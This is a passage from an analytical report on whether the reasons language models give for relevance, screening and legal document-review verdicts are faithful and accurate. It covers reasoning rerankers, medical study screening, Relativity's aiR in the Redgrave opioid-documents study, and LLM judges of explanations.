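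This explains how the ranking could be good despite the bias, but not why the rationale prompt improved it. The reasons may have spread the models' errors more evenly over the search systems, but the researchers didn't test this. Sabiazinho-4 used the middle grade much more often when it gave reasons (306 times instead of 184), which might have helped nDCG@10 separate the systems. But DeepSeek-V3.2 used it less often and its ranking improved too. The improvement could also be due to chance, since there were only 46 queries and eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25. Fernandes and colleagues recommend the rationale prompt for comparing search systems, which seems sensible, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on a single document's label.

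### Rerankers that reason before they score

A reranker has to put the documents for a single query in order, so errors on individual documents matter more. Jedidi trained pairs of rerankers on the same 386,000 examples, each consisting of a query, a passage and a yes-or-no verdict from DeepSeek-R1. One reranker in each pair also learned to write out reasoning like DeepSeek-R1's before answering, while the other learned only the verdict. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, repeated the comparison with newer models. In both studies, the rerankers reordered the top 100 results of a BM25 search. These are the average nDCG@10 scores, out of 100:

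| Study and model | Test collections | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedidi, Qwen2.5-7B | MS MARCO (web search) | 62.4 | 57.4 |
| Jedidi, Qwen2.5-7B | BRIGHT (searches that need reasoning) | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | BEIR (mixed) | 43.7 | 39.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | BRIGHT | 26.8 | 20.7 |

Lu and colleagues also trained rerankers that order a whole list at once instead of scoring each document separately. Reasoning affected these rerankers less. The best 8-billion-parameter version scored 27.1 on BRIGHT without reasoning and 25.9 with it.

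To find out what reasoning did to the verdicts, Lu and colleagues gave the rerankers 100 relevant and 200 non-relevant passages per query. On MS MARCO, the 8-billion-parameter rerankers and the model that had supplied their training data accepted these shares:

| Model | Relevant passages accepted | Non-relevant passages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 25.5% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning first | 35.9% | 14.5% |
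| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 14.9% |

Reasoning raised both true and false positives. If mistakes on relevant and non-relevant passages count equally, the reasoning reranker was more accurate. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over MS MARCO and a biology collection, was 67.5%, compared with 62.7% for the reranker without reasoning.

But most candidates in a real search are not relevant. If 10 of 100 were relevant, then at the rates in the table, the reasoning reranker would accept about 4 relevant passages and 13 non-relevant ones, while the other would accept about 3 and 5. Reasoning would therefore add about one relevant passage and eight non-relevant ones.

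The reasoning reranker's rates are close to DeepSeek-R1's, so it may have copied some of R1's tendency to judge documents relevant along with the reasoning. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### How a conclusion flattens the scores

False positives are only part of the problem, because reasoning also makes it harder to rank the passages that the model accepts:

1. These rerankers score a passage by the probability that their next word will be "true" rather than "false".
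2. Without reasoning, that word comes straight after the query and the passage. If the passage answers only part of the query, the probability can fall somewhere in the middle.
3. With reasoning, the word comes after the model's own conclusion. Once the model has written that the passage is relevant, "true" is almost certain.
4. An excellent passage and a barely useful one therefore both score close to 1, and sorting by score may not put the better one first.

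Jedidi gives an example for the query "how to help a jammed finger". The passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. The model's reasoning describes the passage as mainly a comparison that leaves out other treatments, such as icing, and calls it "somewhat relevant". But the model has to answer yes or no, so the reasoning concludes that even a brief mention of treatment is enough, and the passage scores 0.999. The reranker trained only on verdicts gave it 0.374. The reasoning describes the passage fairly, but the score doesn't reflect the shortcomings it lists.

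The same thing happened throughout one of the MS MARCO collections. The verdict-only reranker scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9, and 19.7% above 0.9. The reasoning reranker scored almost none in the middle range and 29.0% above 0.9. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning also made the scores less accurate as probabilities. When they grouped passages by score and compared each group's average score with how often the model was right, the average gap was 0.105 without reasoning and 0.151 with it.

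Two of Jedidi's experiments support this explanation. In the one mentioned earlier, switching off the reasoning raised the share of scores in the middle range to 21.4%. nDCG@10 rose from 57.4 to 58.8 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.8 on BRIGHT, even though the verdicts generally became less precise. In the other, Jedidi averaged the scores from eight separate rounds of reasoning, which also produced more scores in the middle range and raised nDCG@10 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT. Neither change made the reasoning reranker as good as the one that had never learned to reason.

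### Searches that take several steps

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning comes from BRIGHT, a set of 12 collections in which shared words and topics are often not enough to find the right document. In some of them, the query is a mathematical problem and the relevant document is a theorem that helps to solve it. Jedidi's 3-billion-parameter reranker did better with reasoning on six of the 12. On programming questions from Stack Overflow, it scored 24.3 with reasoning and 16.9 without. Its average across all 12 was still slightly lower with reasoning (23.6 against 24.6), and the 7-billion-parameter version did better with reasoning only on a collection of competition mathematics. This suggests that writing out the steps can help a small model with problems it fails to work out directly.

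Larger models sometimes kept this benefit. The 8-billion-parameter list reranker that Lu and colleagues trained also did better with reasoning on six of the 12 collections. After reinforcement learning that rewarded good rankings, that number fell to three.

Reasoning about the query helped much more than reasoning about each document. Plain BM25 scored 14.5 on BRIGHT in tests by Lu and colleagues. In Jedidi's tests, it scored 27.0 when GPT-4's reasoning about each query was added to the search text. The best list reranker that did no reasoning of its own rose from 27.1 to 35.3 on queries expanded in this way, though some of that gain may have come from having better candidates to reorder.

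This kind of reasoning describes what a useful document might contain before the model has seen any, so it can't turn into an argument for a particular document. None of the rerankers in these comparisons had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Reasons for excluding medical studies

A medical systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and screens them against fixed criteria, usually with two people reading each title and abstract. In *LitAutoScreener*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tool that gives a reason for each exclusion, and compared its reasons with those of human reviewers. They tested it on 1,133 titles and abstracts from a review of the safety of vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus. The tool checked the treatment, the people studied, the outcomes and the study design in turn.

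| Model | Wrong verdicts | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98.85% |
| DeepSeek-chat 2.5 | 13 | 96.47% |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 12 | 94.79% |

The percentages are consistent with 13, 40 and 59 mismatched reasons among the 1,133 records. If those counts are right, Kimi reached the right verdict but gave a different reason from the reviewers for at least 47 records. Some of these differences are harmless, because a study can fail several criteria, but others are mistakes. For example, Kimi and DeepSeek didn't recognise that palivizumab, an antibody given to infants, isn't a vaccine, and apparently excluded a study of it on other grounds.

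DeepSeek also wrongly excluded a randomised trial of an RSV vaccine, apparently because the abstract contained no safety results. The reviewers had kept it because such trials generally report safety in the full text. Like the claim that a patent document never mentioned parity, DeepSeek's reason was true of the text it had read but didn't justify the verdict.

Agreement was high partly because the tool chose from a few fixed reasons and its own developers evaluated it. They didn't test it without asking for reasons, so we can't tell from their figures whether giving reasons made its verdicts more accurate.

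Explanations in free text leave more room for error. In *Validation of automated paper screening for esophagectomy systematic review*, Ramchandani, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 screen 1,967 records on complications after surgery to remove the oesophagus. Its justifications averaged about 1,400 characters, and the human screeners found them useful, especially for settling disagreements. But some justifications cited the wrong exclusion criterion or one that didn't exist. The researchers don't report how many had these errors, and the human screeners hadn't recorded their own reasons to compare with GPT-4's.

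The researchers ran the screening twice, first for risk factors before, during or after surgery, then only for those before surgery. Any study that meets the second criterion also meets the first, yet GPT-4 accepted 70 records under the second that it had rejected under the first. Random variation between runs may explain some of these contradictions, but GPT-4 gave reasons for both decisions each time.

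Reviewers can approve explanations that contain such errors. In *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), three experts rated 95% to 99% of a model's explanations as clear or highly clear, but such ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seem.

### Asking a model to explain a mistake

In *Automated Paper Screening for Clinical Reviews Using Large Language Models* (2024), Guo, Gupta and colleagues had GPT models screen 24,307 titles and abstracts, answering only "included" or "excluded". The models found 76% of the studies that human reviewers had included. The researchers then asked for explanations of a few decisions and published two in which GPT had been wrong.

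In two examples, GPT's explanation contradicted its decision. In the first, GPT had excluded a study that compared death rates among hospital patients with COVID-19 who did or did not receive ivermectin. When asked why, it replied that the study met all the criteria and should be included. In the second, GPT had included a broad article on COVID-19 drugs, but wrote in its explanation that the article had to be excluded.

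Guo and colleagues describe this as GPT correcting itself, but they had already given it the reviewers' verdict in the prompt. In a further prompt, they told it that its decision was incorrect and asked why, so it only had to argue for the answer it had been given. For the article on COVID-19 drugs, it changed its argument, objecting first to the type of study and then to the lack of any mention of ivermectin. Neither objection explains why it had included the article. By contrast, the models that had to explain an automated agent's errors usually defended them. Whether a model defends or reverses a decision seems to depend heavily on what the prompt implies.

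A fairer test would also tell a model that a correct answer is wrong. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) did something similar with brainteasers. When models were shown the correct solution beside their own flawed one, they could generally find their mistake, and OpenAI's o3 and two DeepSeek models did so more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers presented the flawed solution as correct and asked the models to correct a sound human solution, they very often did. A model changing its answer is therefore weak evidence that its first answer was wrong.

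Newer models also admit their errors readily. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to infer authors' ages from their writing, then were told the real ages and explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, but its judgements also depended on the bias it described more than any other model's did.

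When models check their own work without any hint about the answer, they may make more answers worse than better. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed their answers to materials science problems, improving 233 and making 342 worse. When a right answer became wrong, the model had usually found a fault that didn't exist. Wrong answers most often stayed wrong because the model just repeated them.

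Training can also bias a model's self-corrections towards one answer. The model in *CARF* (2026), which screens scientific articles, corrected itself while reasoning about 11 of 166 eligible articles. In four of these cases, it wrongly excluded an article it had first accepted. Most of the expert feedback in its training had overturned inclusions, so it had learned to associate correcting itself with excluding articles.

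### When to ask for a reason

Reasons are most likely to improve a verdict when the model writes them first and uses them to work out something the verdict depends on, such as the theorem behind a problem. They make little or no difference when the verdict already exists, as in the ivermectin case, or when the model would have given much the same grade anyway, as GPT-5-mini did on the Brazilian regulations. They do harm when a firm conclusion hides a partial match, or when the model relies on its own faulty notes, as Qwen3-30B did with its summaries of patent features. A developer can't tell which of these will happen from the quality of the writing, so they have to compare verdicts with and without reasons on documents that experts have judged.

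Even when a reason doesn't improve the judgement, it can show people what went wrong. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined 108 disagreements between models and researchers in six software engineering reviews, using the models' short rationales where available. One model rejected a study because it didn't count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the opposite mistake and took almost any claim of industrial relevance as evidence that a study was carried out in industry. Both errors suggest that the researchers could have defined the criterion more precisely. In five of the 108 cases, Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that the human screeners had made the mistake.

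## Document review in litigation, where the experts also disagree

Researchers can rewrite a screening criterion that is too vague, as Mäntylä and colleagues' results suggest some should, but lawyers usually have to apply a criterion that their opponent wrote. In US civil litigation, each side can request documents from the other, and the recipient must search its files for responsive documents, those that fall under the request. Omrani, Yang and colleagues note in *Beyond the Bar* that in a large case, teams of dozens to hundreds of people may have to label millions of documents.

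For more than a decade, courts have accepted technology-assisted review, or TAR, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts their decisions on the rest. In one common form, active learning, the software keeps learning while the lawyers work and moves the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. Unlike this software, newer tools based on language models give reasons for their predictions.

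### What aiR shows the lawyer

One such tool is aiR for Review, from the legal software company Relativity. A lawyer writes instructions that describe the case and what counts as relevant. The tool then sends each document to a language model with these instructions. The model handles every document separately and learns nothing from the previous ones, according to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, which named GPT-4o as the model in 2025. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, from September 2026, lists what comes back:

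| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Score | 4 (highly relevant), 3 (relevant), 2 (borderline), 1 or 0 (not relevant), −1 (error) |
| Rationale | Why the document received this score |
| Consideration | A counterargument: assumptions the model made, or facts that could reverse the prediction |
| Citations | Up to five supporting excerpts from the document |

Relativity's *aiR for Review Analysis* explains that the reviewer sees all this beside the document and can click a citation to jump to the highlighted passage. The counterargument could alert the reviewer to a weak verdict, although the same model writes both sides.

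The software also checks whether the quoted passages occur in the document. If one doesn't seem to be there, the document gets an error instead of a score. This check catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the label, like those in the Wikipedia test. Scores can shift slightly when the same instructions run again, for example from 1 to 2, which matters if a law firm treats borderline documents as responsive.

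Relativity states in its marketing that the rationale gives "immediate insight into why aiR made specific coding decisions". In this report's terms, Relativity is claiming that the rationales are faithful, and experiments such as Young's give good reason to doubt that.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 four lawyers at the US firm Redgrave published a working paper that compared aiR with a conventional review. They used 45,004 documents from the files of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer, which the University of California, San Francisco keeps in a public archive. One of the four, Keeling, describes the criterion in *Results Are In*. A document that mentioned opioids or sales was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances.

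Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*, describes how the two reviews worked. For aiR, a Redgrave lawyer revised the instructions 43 times over about 18 hours, then ran the tool once on the whole collection. For the conventional review, 24 contract lawyers (temporary staff who do the first reading) spent about 1,123 hours working through 34,409 documents in the order that Relativity's active learning software suggested. They then read the remaining 10,595, which the software had ranked as unlikely to be responsive. Their employer, Cimplifi, states in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the lawyers didn't know they were part of a study.

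Kevin Reiss, a Redgrave lawyer and co-author of the paper, served as the expert. He read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and marked 73 as responsive. Measured against his decisions, the two reviews did as follows:

| | aiR | Contract lawyers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive, expert agreed | 64 | 47 |
| Marked responsive, expert disagreed | 160 | 73 |
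| Missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The counts in the second row follow from the published precision. The recall figures are uncertain because the sample contains only 73 responsive documents. Their 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the contract lawyers.

### What 28.6% precision means for the reasons

About seven in ten of the reasons aiR gave for its "responsive" labels supported a label the expert rejected. If the sample is representative, aiR marked about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents as responsive, and the expert would have rejected around 7,200 of those labels.

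aiR reached nearly 88% recall only because the study counted its borderline and error categories as responsive. Rationales for borderline documents presumably express some doubt, and documents with errors have no rationale. If only "relevant" and "highly relevant" count, aiR's agreement with the expert improves, and the published overlap implies a precision of at least 45%. As with aiR, the expert rejected most of the documents that the contract lawyers had marked responsive (61%).

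Keeling defends the low precision by noting that responsive documents were rare, at about 7% of the collection. The arithmetic partly supports him. aiR accepted about 17% of the documents that the expert considered non-responsive. At the same error rates, its precision would rise to between 56% and 63% on a collection where 20% to 25% of documents were responsive. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports an earlier test on 1,600 documents from a real case, in which aiR had 89% recall and 85% precision.

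But precision isn't always low when few documents are responsive. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, who helped to develop technology-assisted review, reanalysed the Redgrave data in October 2026. Their paper, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, cites tests from 2009 in which only 0.3% to 1.5% of emails were responsive, yet precision ranged from 67% to 88%. They add that if Keeling is right about rarity, results would be worse on collections with fewer responsive documents. At aiR's error rates, precision would fall to about 7% if 1.5% of documents were responsive.

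The study graded only the labels, and Cameron objects in *Gen AI TAR* that none of its measurements show whether the reasoning was right. Some of the 160 rejected labels may have come with false statements about the document, and others with an accurate description but a broader reading of the criterion than the expert's. Nobody has published a count of either.

### When the expert read the reasons

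After his blind review, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had marked responsive. This time he could see aiR's rationales and citations. He changed ten to responsive and, as Cameron reports, another six to borderline. He stood by his decision on the other 135.

Keeling presents the ten documents as ones that aiR helped the expert find. Cameron replies that the rationales may have persuaded the expert without being right, since no second expert checked the changes. The expert also didn't reconsider documents that he had marked responsive and aiR had not, so the test couldn't show whether aiR's rationales would have led him to reverse correct decisions on those. Cameron also says that the study shows automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily) in real conditions. That goes too far, because his own objection is that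 nobody can tell whether the expert was misled.

Another, simpler explanation is that people change their minds when they look again. In earlier work, Cormack and Grossman had a state archivist classify the same documents at different times. The overlap between his two sets of decisions was between 0.602 and 0.806, depending on the category. If all ten changes in the Redgrave study stand, the overlap between the expert's original 73 responsive documents and his revised 83 is 73 / 83, or 0.88. The comparison is loose, because the expert revisited only some of his decisions and the task was different. Still, he might have changed several of the ten if he had reread the documents without the rationales. A fair test would have included a comparison group with no rationales.

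Accepting all ten changes raises aiR's precision only from 28.6% to 33%. So the reader who found some of its reasons convincing still rejected about two thirds of its labels.

The expert had committed to a judgement before he saw any reasons, but reviewers who see aiR's rationale from the start may be easier to sway. In a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), data analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of decisions with two defensible options.

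### Why 88% and 64% are not comparable

The contract lawyers had the final say in one review but not in the other. In the conventional review, a document counted as responsive only if a contract lawyer had marked it so. In the aiR review, the tool's label stood without a human check. Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the two tools under the same rule, first with the contract lawyers' approval required and then without it:

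| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The first row shows how much the contract lawyers' decisions limited the result. They had read every document but agreed with the expert on only about 64% of those he considered responsive, so no software could have done better while their approval was required. The active learning software showed them about 71 of the expert's 73 documents early, and they rejected about 24 of these. Nearly all the documents that the conventional review missed were therefore ones a person had read and rejected.

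The second row makes active learning look better than it was, because the software reached 97.2% by selecting 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, which implies a precision of only about 9%. aiR selected about 22%. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the cost of review would most likely make this use of active learning disproportionate. Their comparison across cut-off points is better evidence. It shows that aiR can beat active learning at some points, but the differences are within sampling error. "Comparable" is a fair description, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample with 73 responsive documents.

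They also tested a program of their own, which learns from a fixed number of decisions and gives no reasons for its own. Trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, it roughly matched aiR and agreed with the expert slightly better than the lawyers who had trained it. BERT also did well without giving reasons in the patent tests, but only by using clues in the wording of the claims. No such shortcut is known here, so this result is better evidence that a tool can judge relevance as well as aiR without explaining its decisions. aiR still needed less of lawyers' time. Its instructions took 18 hours to write, while making 2,000 decisions would take about 65 hours at the contract lawyers' pace. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what extra use of aiR would cost.

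Redgrave had already conceded part of the objection in its paper. The paper describes the 64% as the result of the reviewers, the quality checks and the training process together, and "not a property of the algorithm in isolation", as Robinson reports. Redgrave also gave Cormack and Grossman the data, and has said it will analyse the contract lawyers' review of the full collection in future work. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the headline in Redgrave's own announcement, that generative AI outperforms TAR. This evidence doesn't justify the headline, but the study does support the claim that a lawyer with aiR found more of the documents that a colleague considered responsive than this team of contract lawyers did.

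Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Keeling published his summary on Relativity's blog, and Cormack and Grossman are defending methods they invented. The study covers only one case, one set of instructions (which Redgrave has kept confidential) and one team. The opioid litigation was widely reported, so the language model's training data may have included more about it than about an ordinary dispute.

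### How much lawyers disagree

Cormack and Grossman used overlap to compare the expert's decisions with those of the contract lawyers and aiR, and listed earlier results alongside. The last column below converts each overlap into the number of documents two judges would have in common if each marked 100 as responsive.

| Who is compared | Overlap | In common out of 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's expert and the contract lawyers | 0.322 | 49 |
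| Redgrave's expert and aiR, borderline and error documents included | 0.275 | 43 |
| Redgrave's expert and aiR, borderline and error documents excluded | 0.421 | 59 |
| Retired analysts, two comparisons | 0.295 and 0.350 | 46 and 52 |
| Original reviewers and two later teams, documents for the US Department of Justice | 0.163 and 0.158 | 28 and 27 |
| A state archivist and himself, three categories | 0.602–0.806 | 75–89 |

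aiR falls on either side of the contract lawyers, depending on whether borderline and error documents count. If they don't, aiR agreed with the expert better than the contract lawyers did. But this doesn't necessarily make aiR a better reader. The lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions worked at the same firm as the expert and co-wrote the study with him, so the two may simply have understood the criterion in the same way. Cormack and Grossman raise this possibility, and the data can't rule it out.

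Suppose a sales manager at the opioid company emails her team to remind them to finish their training on marketing rules by Friday. aiR marks the email responsive and explains that it is evidence of compliance because it shows the company requiring staff to learn the rules. A contract lawyer agrees. The expert rejects the email because a reminder shows only that the company had scheduled some training, not that anyone followed the rules.

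The rationale describes the email accurately. The expert and the contract lawyer disagree about what "evidence of compliance" means, so the rationale is correct by only one lawyer's criterion. More eloquent wording might persuade more readers to accept the broad interpretation, but whether that interpretation is right depends on what the request was meant to cover, which the parties can negotiate and a judge can decide.

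Now suppose the rationale included the claim that the whole team had completed the training. That would be false on any interpretation, as anyone could confirm by reading the email. An expert's rejection doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The 28.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of aiR's explanations were sound, just as 39.2% doesn't measure how many of the contract lawyers' decisions were reasonable.

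Differences in interpretation don't explain every rejected label. The archivist agreed with himself much more closely than different reviewers agreed with one another, so one person can apply a criterion fairly consistently. Many rejected labels could therefore reflect real mistakes by both people and software. In patent examination, too, disagreement between experts could not explain most of the models' wrong verdicts.

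### Why lawyers rely on samples

A single reason can't settle whether a label is right, so lawyers measure how often a review's labels agree with an expert's on a random sample. They use precision, recall and elusion, the share of documents set aside as non-responsive that are responsive. In the Redgrave study, elusion was about 1% for aiR and 3% for the contract lawyers. Relativity also offers a way to estimate all three measures before the full review begins. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, some of whom work at Relativity, explain in a law review article how to check whether an AI review meets the federal rules.

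Reading aiR's reasons could not replace this, because the nine responsive documents it missed were among the 776 sampled documents it had set aside, and it normally gives no citations for such documents.

The sample has to cover the whole process, however. Cameron notes that the conventional review team sampled the documents it had set aside and concluded that it had found 100% of the responsive material. When the expert sampled the entire collection, the figure was 64%. The team's check could not detect responsive documents that a contract lawyer had read and wrongly rejected, and the software had learned from those mistakes.

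Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains why sampling works for document review and not for most other legal uses of AI. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, studied the rules and guidelines on AI that apply in the state's courts. They tell lawyers to understand a tool's limits and verify its output, but for tools that draft legal text, there is hardly any evidence on how often they fail or how easily a reader can notice. The rules make up for this with training, checklists and human review. Document review is the exception, for three reasons:

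- The collection is fixed, and each document gets a label, so it is possible to count errors.
- An expert can label a sample at reasonable cost.
- The legal standard is itself a matter of rates. A review may miss some documents and still be acceptable, whereas one invented case in a court filing is a serious failure.

Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a generated text, such as a misquoted source, from omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the text never mentions. A reader can find errors in the text by checking it against the sources, but can find omissions only by redoing the work. Some errors in the text are also harder to find than others. Williams cites a test in which software for checking citations in legal briefs reliably found cases that didn't exist, but didn't reliably find descriptions that misrepresented what a real case had decided. Relativity's check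 on quotations has the same limitation.

aiR produces a label and a generated text for each document, so only half of its output fits the established method. Williams argues that statistics don't apply to a generated document because each one is unique. This is too strict for rationales, since a tool that writes thousands of them to the same instructions creates a population that someone could sample. The harder problem is agreeing on what makes a rationale correct when lawyers disagree about the labels.

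Williams also defines appropriate reliance on such a tool as accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a researcher has to measure both rates. The expert's second look at the 151 documents came close to such a measurement, but nobody can calculate either rate from it without an independent decision on which of aiR's labels were right.

Courts have so far treated aiR like earlier review software. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on June 30, 2026, a federal court in California called it "a form of technology-assisted review" (DLA Piper, 2026). The plaintiffs had asked for details such as error rates, elusion estimates and the procedure for human checks. The court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. That requirement is hard for the other side to meet, since it never receives the documents that the review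 missed. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want such figures to negotiate for them before the exchange of documents begins.

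## Asking a second model to grade the explanation

To find out how many of aiR's rationales were sound, an expert would have to check each one against its document. A second language model could do this instead. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such LLM judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. Strong ones have agreed with people's preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time. PatRe, PatEx-Gym and PatentAgentBench all relied on LLM judges.

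A judge may approve a rationale because it reads well. Judges tend to favour their own output, and later research linked this to a preference for familiar text. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested the risk of being swayed by an explanation more directly, using questions about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion. Many models also overrate relevance, so a judge may repeat the first model's mistake and accept both the wrong label and the argument for it.

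Much depends on whether the judge has a reference, meaning the reasons an expert wrote for the same case. In the bicycle lamp case, the examiner noted that the document lacks a thirty-second timer. A judge given that note only has to check the rationale to find that it never mentions the missing timer, while a judge without the note must first work out from the document that the timer is missing.

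### True reasons that miss the point

When the grader has no reference, the wording of the question matters a great deal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which alone barred it. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high but did not mention the home, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again. A program that applied the rules could identify exactly which explanations had this flaw.

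Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. Asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, the better judges found most of the flawed ones. The table shows how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen explanation without the flaw above one with it, counting ties as half (guessing gives 50%):

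| Judge | "Are the reasons correct?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 67% |

The lamp rationale would also pass the first question, because it describes the document accurately. A judge asked whether the document discloses every feature of the claim would at least have to look for the timer. But checking a claim against a long document is harder than applying a few explicit rules, so these results may not apply to that task. Qwen was also a poor judge even with the better question, which only became clear by comparing its judgements with the exact answers.

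### Judges and lawyers on human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared model judges with a legal expert. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques to extract the parts of each case that mattered most to the prediction. MaRC looks for short stretches of text that preserve the prediction when the rest is hidden and weaken it when removed. ISR scores the importance of words in several ways and keeps the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most.

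These rationales come from measuring the classifier, so they are more likely to be faithful than a model's own account. MaRC's fragments scored 0.61, ISR's 0.28 and random fragments 0.25, where 1 means the fragments fully preserve the classifier's confidence. ISR did better on the removal test.

The expert read the rationales for ten cases without the surrounding text and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation, and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. MaRC's rationales failed both tests in seven cases and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", and some broke off just before a key fact. A second expert had picked whole paragraphs or long passages from the same cases. These were far more informative, although they contained less text in total than MaRC's rationales.

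Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B then judged the same 30 sets of rationales, ten from each technique and ten from the second expert. The best agreement with the first expert was a kappa of 0.40, for Llama on sufficiency. This usually counts as fair agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be negligible or substantial. The interval included zero in 16 of the 18 combinations of judge, question and prompt that the researchers tried. Showing the judges the expert's assessments of four other cases raised Gemma's kappa on sufficiency from −0.03 to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30.

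The judge models could agree with each other and still disagree with the expert. With a polished version of the expert's examples, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. Even when a model reached the same verdict as the expert, its reason could be different. The expert rejected one set of fragments, from a Russian case about an eviction, as random words. Gemma also rejected the set, but its stated reason was that the fragments described a property dispute rather than interference with private or family life.

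We can learn little from this experiment about the danger of fluent text, because the fragments were far from fluent. The model judges were also old by 2026. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the same court. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored how comprehensive each step was compared with the Court's own reasoning, which all six could see.

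The judges agreed with one another more than the students did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the students. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. The correlations were weak partly because most of the students' scores were 4s and 5s, which left little variation for a judge to match. A rough calculation from the students' alpha suggests that even an ideal judge's scores would have correlated with their average at only about 0.5.

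The students' scores didn't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones either. GPT-5.4's reasoning averaged 4.27 out of 5 for comprehensiveness when it predicted the Court's decision correctly and 4.20 when it didn't. A model judge that matched the students' scores perfectly would therefore have been no help in finding the wrong predictions.

### A good average with a bad score for claims

A judge can also agree well with an expert overall but fail on the part that matters most. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), AI systems turned ten scientific reports into more than a hundred draft patent applications. A judge scored every draft five times from 1 to 10 on five dimensions, and a patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts on the same dimensions. Assessing a draft includes judging how its claims would hold up against the prior art, although the drafts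 are not relevance rationales.

| Dimension | Correlation with attorney | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure strength (how fully the text supports the claims) | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Filing readiness | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience (how well the draft would withstand an examiner's objections) | 0.042 | +1.58 |
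| Overall | 0.717 | +1.85 |

The overall score is the average of the five dimensions, so the dimensions that vary most from draft to draft have the most influence on its correlation. An invented example with two dimensions shows how far this can go:

| Draft | Claims: judge / attorney | Figures: judge / attorney | Average: judge / attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 7 | 4 / 2 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
| B | 6 / 6 | 7 / 6 | 6.5 / 6 |
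| C | 7 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 8.5 / 7.5 |

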